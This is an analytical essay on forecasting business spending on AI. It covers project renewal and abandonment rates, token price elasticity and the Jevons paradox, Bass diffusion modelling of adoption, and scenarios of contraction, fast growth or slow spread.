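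Many companies have no procedure that ties an AI project's renewal to its return. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 31% had rules for when a pilot should not go into regular use, and only 17% had rules for abandoning a low-value project already in use. At the other 83%, someone has to choose to raise the question, and that person is often a manager who originally supported the project. Companies with rules for projects already in use were 2.6 times as likely to be among Gartner's best performers, but the rules may not have caused their success, because Gartner defined that group partly by how highly the chief executive rated AI's value.

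More companies could adopt such rules as pressure to save money increases. In the same survey, 58% of technology executives said they were under more pressure to cut costs with AI, while 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of their technology.

### Abandoned projects

Companies cancel many AI projects before they reach regular use. Gartner forecast that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after an initial trial by the end of 2025, as APMdigest reported, though people often repeat this forecast as a result. In survey results published in 2025 by S&P Global, a financial data company, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had dropped 46% of its trials before putting them into use.

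Total business spending on AI grew rapidly over the same period. Spending can grow even when companies cancel most of their pilots, because a pilot costs much less than a full deployment. If a company runs 20 pilots at $10,000 each, it spends $200,000. If four succeed and it cancels the rest, expanding those four at $250,000 a year each costs $1 million a year, five times the cost of all 20 pilots.

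Whether the company makes money depends on how much the four surviving projects earn. If each brings in $400,000 a year, the company earns $1.6 million in the first full year, enough to cover the $1 million and all the pilots. If each brings in $200,000, the company loses money even on the projects it considers successful. The abandonment rate is 80% in both cases, so a forecaster learns more from how the surviving projects perform. S&P Global's figures don't cover that, and none of these surveys follows individual contracts from a measured return to a renewal decision.

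### Other reasons to renew

For many companies, AI costs too little to justify a careful study of its return. The median American company with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, according to Baslandze and colleagues, and the median smaller company expected to spend $12,500. For a company with 500 employees who cost $80,000 each, $300,000 is 0.75% of the payroll. A small company could easily spend more than $12,500 in staff time on a proper comparison between employees with and without AI. Few finance departments calculate the return on email, and Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that companies increasingly treat chatbots, like office software, as "a necessary cost of doing business".

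Employees also want to keep their tools. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that the share of British public-sector workers using generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%. In the European Union, 65% used it, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Bonney and colleagues likewise find that workers use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. If an employer cancels its licences, many employees will probably continue with personal accounts, where the employer has less control over confidential data. That risk alone may justify renewing a cheap licence, although it doesn't justify buying the most expensive product.

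Coding agents may also reduce what a company spends on other software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Those savings appear in the software budget, so a review of the AI budget could miss them. If the company cancels its coding agents, it has to maintain the software it built without them or buy a replacement.

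Past spending can lead a company to renew for good or bad reasons. Suppose the company in the J-curve example gains only $150,000 a year from its new procedures and pays $100,000 a year for the AI they depend on. At a net gain of $50,000 a year, it would take 30 years to recover the $1.5 million, so the project was a mistake. But the $1.5 million is gone either way, and renewing leaves the company $50,000 a year better off than canceling. If the procedures gained it only $80,000 a year, it should cancel. An executive who had championed the project might renew anyway, to avoid admitting the mistake or for fear of falling behind rivals, particularly at a company with no rules for stopping.

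These reasons are more likely to lead a company to renew a small contract than a large one, because it will take the trouble to check whether a $10 million contract is worth renewing. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, as did 25% of those in technology, the industry that uses coding agents most. The high performers were about three times as likely as others to say costs had limited their use of coding agents. Even companies that earn a good return therefore restrict AI when the bill is high enough, and those large bills provide most of the suppliers' revenue.

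## Forecasting business spending on AI

Extrapolating AI suppliers' total revenue doesn't account for whether their largest customers will renew. It also doesn't show whether revenue grew because more firms bought AI, each firm used more of it, or prices changed. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating these three factors separately.

### The parts of the bill

For AI that firms pay for by usage:

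spending = paying firms × users per firm × tokens per user × price per token

Suppose that 1,000 firms have 200 users each, and each user uses 5 million tokens a month at $2 per million. The firms spend $2 million a month in total. A year later, their mandates have ended, and all the firms are still customers but have only 150 users each. Each user now uses 8 million tokens a month, and the price has fallen to $1.58 per million. The firms use 20% more tokens and spend about 5% less.

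A mandate mostly raises the number of companies with AI contracts and the number of employees with accounts, because a board can require both. A usage target also raises tokens per user, though some of the extra use may serve only to meet the target, as at the medical-device company. No single company's mandate sets the price per token, but when executives start asking for savings, staff move work to cheaper models and the average price the company pays falls.

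For seat licences, a fixed fee replaces the last two parts of the formula, so spending depends only on the number of seats and the fee. An agent that starts automatically has no user, so a forecaster has to count the agent as a user or estimate its tokens separately.

### How much more use a price cut requires

If the price per token falls by 21% in a month, as it did for Ramp's customers in October, firms have to use about 27% more tokens to spend the same amount (1 / 0.79 = 1.27). If the price kept falling that fast for a year, it would end up 94% lower, and firms would have to use 17 times as many tokens to keep suppliers' revenue from falling.

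Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%. When elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises total spending, and when it is below 1, a price cut lowers it. If elasticity stays constant, spending changes by a factor of (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity). For a 21% price cut, this gives:

| Elasticity | Change in tokens used | Change in spending |
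|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +13% | −11% |
| 1 | +27% | None |
| 1.5 | +42% | +13% |
| 2 | +60% | +27% |

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives an example of a customer with an elasticity of exactly 1. A bank has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and its supplier cuts token prices to a tenth of what they were. The bank reviews ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million, because the head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance chief to increase the budget for a product that has become cheaper.

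Many AI investors expect an elasticity well above 1 and call this the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. His claim about quantity clearly holds for AI. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion two years later, 330 times as many. But AI suppliers need customers to spend more, and a large rise in use doesn't guarantee that.

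### Whether cheaper AI has raised total spending

OpenRouter, a platform popular with developers, publishes figures for use and spending. The last column below shows the elasticity each pair of figures would imply if price were the only reason use had changed.

| Customers and period in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | 2.2 |
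| OpenRouter, August | +47% | +7% | 1.2 |
| Ramp, October | +29% | +1.65% | 1.1 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks in November | +39% | 0% | 1.0 |

The first and last rows come from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). It reports that OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter, up to 16 November. The data exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from AI developers.

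The implied elasticities are probably too high, because firms would have used more AI even at constant prices. If Ramp's customers would have used 10% more tokens in October anyway, as they found new work for their agents, the price cut explains a rise of only 17%. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, and spending would have fallen by 7% without the new work. OpenRouter's figure of 5.5 has the same problem, because some companies were still encouraging engineers to use as many tokens as possible in the second quarter, which would have raised use whatever the price.

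In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) puts the elasticity on Ramp even higher, at 4.3, based on an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43% fall in price. Those figures imply that spending rose 6.3-fold, but Tunguz reports 4.7-fold. Using the reported spending instead of the reported fall in price gives an elasticity of 2.8. Both estimates assume that lower prices caused all the growth in token use.

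OpenAI's temporary price cut on its Terra and Luna models, from 27 July to 14 August, is a better test. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by a tenth. If Luna's price was 80% lower, its revenue nearly tripled. But OpenAI's models took most of their added share from other developers. A price cut can therefore greatly increase one supplier's revenue while adding little to customers' total spending.

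*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, found a much smaller response. The researchers compared companies that offered the same open-source model at different prices, so the quality of the model could not affect the result, and estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1. Elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because customers in the study could respond to a higher price by switching to another company selling the same model, and they can't escape a general price rise that way. The researchers concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect was limited in the short run, though firms may respond more strongly once they have time to design new uses.

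### How Goldman Sachs and Slok read the figures

Two senior people at Goldman Sachs have warned that growing use of AI isn't producing enough revenue. In 赵's *每百万Token跌破1美元*, Rich Privorotsky, head of one of the bank's trading desks, points to August, when an index of token prices fell by 29% and spending barely grew. 金融界's *“Token跌穿一美元”的图表刷屏全网* (2026) calculates that token use would have to rise by 40.8% to offset such a fall. It also notes that Privorotsky's comments are a trading note, not an official forecast by Goldman's researchers. In a later call, Anshul Sehgal, co-head of the bank's bond, currency and commodity business, said that token spending had been growing by about 10% a month but had stalled for six weeks, according to 新浪财经's *Token支出增速出现停滞* (2026).

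Privorotsky also doubts that charging by the token can last. Firms keep paying that way only if models are too large for them to run on their own machines, free models aren't good enough, and the firms' need for computing is too irregular to justify buying equipment. If a firm pays $1,000 a month for tokens and a $10,000 machine could do the same work for three years, the machine would cost about $278 a month plus electricity. The firm could then stop paying the AI supplier without using less AI.

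Torsten Slok of Apollo has changed his position. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as calling the rise in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". The evidence was that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. But 赵 explains that this index measures the average price paid per million tokens. Its rise more likely meant customers had moved to more expensive models. By the end of August, the index had fallen by more than half from its May peak.

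In Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, Slok suggested that demand for computing may exist only when it is effectively free. Wallstreetcn reports that Slok also described the demand curve as flat and very sensitive to price. A flat curve means high elasticity, so customers spend more in total when prices fall, which is what the Jevons argument depends on. The stalled spending instead suggests an elasticity close to 1, where total spending stays about the same as prices fall. Slok's warning fits better as a claim about price rises, because customers may quickly use less if suppliers raise prices to cover their costs.

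Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for the Jevons argument. Tunguz notes that the company's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost of a task in November 2025. But the increase can't be attributed to price alone, because a new model can also attract customers by doing better work, and many boards were pressing their companies to adopt AI at the time.

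The average price could also rise again. According to Dubach, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available models on standard tests rises 3- to 18-fold because those models are larger and reason for longer. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens written, twice the price of Opus 5. If firms keep moving to the best model, spending can grow even as older models become almost free.

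### Two groups of customers with the same early growth

Apart from prices, a forecaster needs to know how many customers are buying under pressure from their boards. Suppose a supplier has one group of customers that buys because boards insist and another that buys because staff find AI useful. While the mandates last, both groups increase their spending by 20% a year, the first to meet higher targets and the second to do more work. New customers also join, and the supplier's revenue rises from $40 million in year 1 to $70 million in year 2 and $100 million in year 3.

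The pressure then ends, and nobody new signs up. The first group renews only half of its spending each year, while the second keeps growing by 20%. What happens next depends on how the $100 million was divided:

| Share of year 3 revenue bought under pressure | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $113 million | $132 million | $157 million |
| 30% | $100 million | $99 million | $108 million | $125 million |
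| 60% | $100 million | $78 million | $73 million | $77 million |

Spending rises in the first case, levels off for a year in the second and falls in the third. A forecaster could not have determined which case applied from anything in the first three years. Even net revenue retention would not have helped, because it was 120% for both groups.

A forecast based on the first year after the pressure ends can instead be too low. In the third case, existing customers cut their spending by 22% in year 4. A forecaster who expected the same cut every year would predict $47 million for year 6, but the actual figure is $77 million. The decline slows because the customers who are leaving make up less and less of the total.

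Spending by new customers could also hide the cuts. In the third case, $22 million from firms with new mandates would keep the supplier's revenue at $100 million in year 4.

### Estimating how many firms will adopt

Frank Bass introduced the standard model of how a new product spreads in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It predicts the number of first-time buyers in each period:

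new adopters = (p + q × N / m) × (m − N)

N is the number of firms that have already adopted, and m is the number that ever will. The coefficient p measures how readily firms adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly they respond to earlier adopters. If m is 1,000, p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, 20 firms adopt in the first year. Once 500 have adopted, another 110 adopt in the next year, but once 900 have, only 38 do, because few are left. Plotted over time, the total forms an S-shaped curve.

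The ceiling matters most to a supplier, and early data contain very little information about it. Here are two markets, one with half the ceiling of the other:

| | Smaller market | Larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (m) | 1,000 firms | 2,000 firms |
| p and q | 0.02 and 0.40 | 0.01 and 0.39 |
| Adopters after 4 years | 134 | 136 |
| Adopters after 10 years | 693 | 914 |

After four years, a difference of two firms is much too small to distinguish the markets, given the errors in any real survey.

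Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) that these errors tend to run in one direction. Forecasters who fit the Bass model to incomplete data often get a ceiling close to the number of firms that have already adopted. As they add later years, the estimated ceiling tends to rise and the estimate of q to fall.

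Wallstreetcn reported Kharazian's view that paid AI adoption among Ramp's customers has reached the top of the S-curve. Adoption was about 57% and growing by around a percentage point a month. There is reason to be cautious about this view, because a curve fitted to those figures could easily put the ceiling just above 57%, whether or not that is the true limit.

If boards copy their rivals, a mandate raises q, the Bass model's measure of imitation. A forecaster who assumes that q will stay at that level will expect too many new customers after the pressure passes. The model also counts only first purchases, so a firm that has bought AI remains an adopter whether it cancels for good or increases its spending tenfold.

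### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2000 Gartner forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. Little more than a year later, it cut the 2004 figure to about $6 trillion. No official worldwide count exists to compare with these forecasts. The US Census Bureau found that American manufacturers received about $1 trillion of electronic orders in 2004, but it included orders over private networks that predated the web. The size of Gartner's error therefore depends on whether those orders count, though they did not help companies that had built online marketplaces because of the forecast.

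Blockchain forecasts were too high. In early 2018 IDC predicted that companies would spend $9.2 billion on blockchain in 2021. In 2021 it estimated that year's spending at $6.6 billion, 28% less. The plans that companies gave Deloitte in 2018 were even further off.

Forecasts of AI spending have often been too low. In 2023 IDC expected spending on generative AI to grow from $16 billion that year to $143 billion in 2027, which implies about $83 billion in 2026. Menlo seems to use a narrower definition, since it counted only $1.7 billion for 2023, yet it estimated spending in September 2026 at an annual rate of $177 billion. PitchBook also estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at far below the figure in the company's filing, and Uber used up its budget for coding agents in about four months.

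Over shorter periods, people have made the opposite mistake and overestimated growth. Adam Sommer, a product director at Ramp, said in June 2026 that the largest AI spenders on its platform had been doubling their spending every month. Three months later, spending per employee in the top 1% was below its July peak. Sina Finance reports that token spending on Ramp rose 42% in July, then 1.5% over August and September combined. At July's growth rate, spending would have doubled in those two months.

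The blockchain forecasts relied on companies carrying out their plans, while the early AI forecasts left out coding agents, which barely existed at the time. These different errors don't support a simple rule such as halving every forecast. A range based on different assumptions about renewals, new uses and prices shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

### Two Gartner forecasts that do not measure demand

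Gartner forecasts that the world will spend $2.59 trillion on AI in 2026, about 15 times Menlo's estimate of business spending. The figures differ mostly because Gartner and Menlo define AI spending differently. Gartner's total includes the servers and other infrastructure that technology companies buy, which made up more than half of an earlier version of the forecast. Dubach calculates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle alone made $560 billion of capital investments in the first nine months of 2026. Using those investments as evidence of demand from other businesses would be circular.

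Adding up revenue from every layer of the AI industry can count the same money more than once. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for an AI application, the application's maker pays $50 of that to an AI developer, and the developer pays $30 of that to a cloud company. The three payments add up to $180, but the insurer spent only $100.

*Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026), an opinion article, cites a 2025 Gartner prediction that companies will cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. That figure is a share of projects, not the amount spent, so spending on agents could rise even if the prediction comes true, just as total AI spending rose while companies were abandoning many of their pilots.

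### Contraction, fast growth or slow spread

Few people predict outright that business spending on AI will fall, but several, including Slok and Privorotsky, doubt that it can support what technology companies are investing. Stringham cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI. In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the largest infrastructure providers to announce a spending cut within six months. Such a cut would not mean that ordinary businesses were spending less on AI. After 2000, telecoms companies cut their investment by more than half while internet traffic kept growing.

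Suppliers and their investors mostly expect fast growth to continue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, quoted by Tunguz, calls the demand the company already has for 2028 "striking". *Jevons or Bust*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that new models have quickly ended every apparent plateau, though it admits that the effect of price is hard to isolate. Tunguz thinks demand for tokens looks unlimited but leaves open whether revenue will follow. Jassy knows more about large orders than any outside economist, but some of those orders come from AI developers such as Anthropic, which also rely on forecasts of business demand.

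The third view is that AI will change business greatly, but slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of that improvement will. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Similarly, an insurer might have a model that can judge claims long before it has changed its procedures, satisfied its regulator and trained its staff.

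Kapoor and colleagues don't forecast business spending, but their argument implies that it could grow for many years, though too slowly for suppliers that have committed money expecting rapid growth. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. This gap could explain why software engineering, where tests can catch many errors, accounts for so much AI spending. It would also make coding a poor guide to how fast other departments will spend. The productivity J-curve gives another reason to expect a delay, because firms have to redesign their work before they benefit.

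*Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (Vellante, 2026) combines parts of the first and third views. Vellante, a technology analyst, thinks the industry could avoid a crash if businesses learn to use AI productively before the supply of computing catches up with demand, and considers 2029 the riskiest year.

The figures up to November 2026 fit slow spread somewhat better than the other two views. Spending had not contracted so far and was still at or near its peak, but on Ramp and OpenRouter it had almost stopped growing. Anthropic's sales through October are evidence against that reading. Both platforms also miss many large contracts, and Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which Ramp's card data don't capture.

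### Figures that would distinguish the three

| Figure to watch | Contraction | Continued fast growth | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by firms whose mandates have ended | Falls and stays lower for two years | Keeps rising steeply | Pauses or rises slowly |
| Total spending after a general price cut | Falls | Rises within months | Stays level, then rises as firms find new uses |
| Spending per employee at the median firm | Falls | Multiplies within a year or two | Rises by a few dollars a year |
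| AI use outside software engineering | Firms close projects | Spreads to most departments quickly | Spreads as each department changes its procedures |
| Firms that redesigned their work early | Do no better than others | Pull ahead soon | Pull ahead after several years |

The data in the first row are the most important and the hardest to find. Suppliers don't usually know when a customer's board stopped pressing for AI adoption, so a researcher would have to match invoices with surveys of the same firms.

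Tunguz plans to watch the gap between growth in tokens and growth in spending during 2027, along with three measures of suppliers' finances: the rent for AI chips compared with token prices, whether leading developers keep gross margins above 40%, and whether their gross profit can cover the computing they have agreed to buy. The three financial measures could worsen even if demand is healthy, just as AWS's profit fell while its sales were still growing.

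The first large test of demand will probably be the Copilot renewals due in the first half of 2027. Many customers will still be under a mandate then. If they cut seats anyway, that would be a strong sign of weak demand. A high renewal rate would be much weaker evidence of strong demand, because the mandates could explain it.
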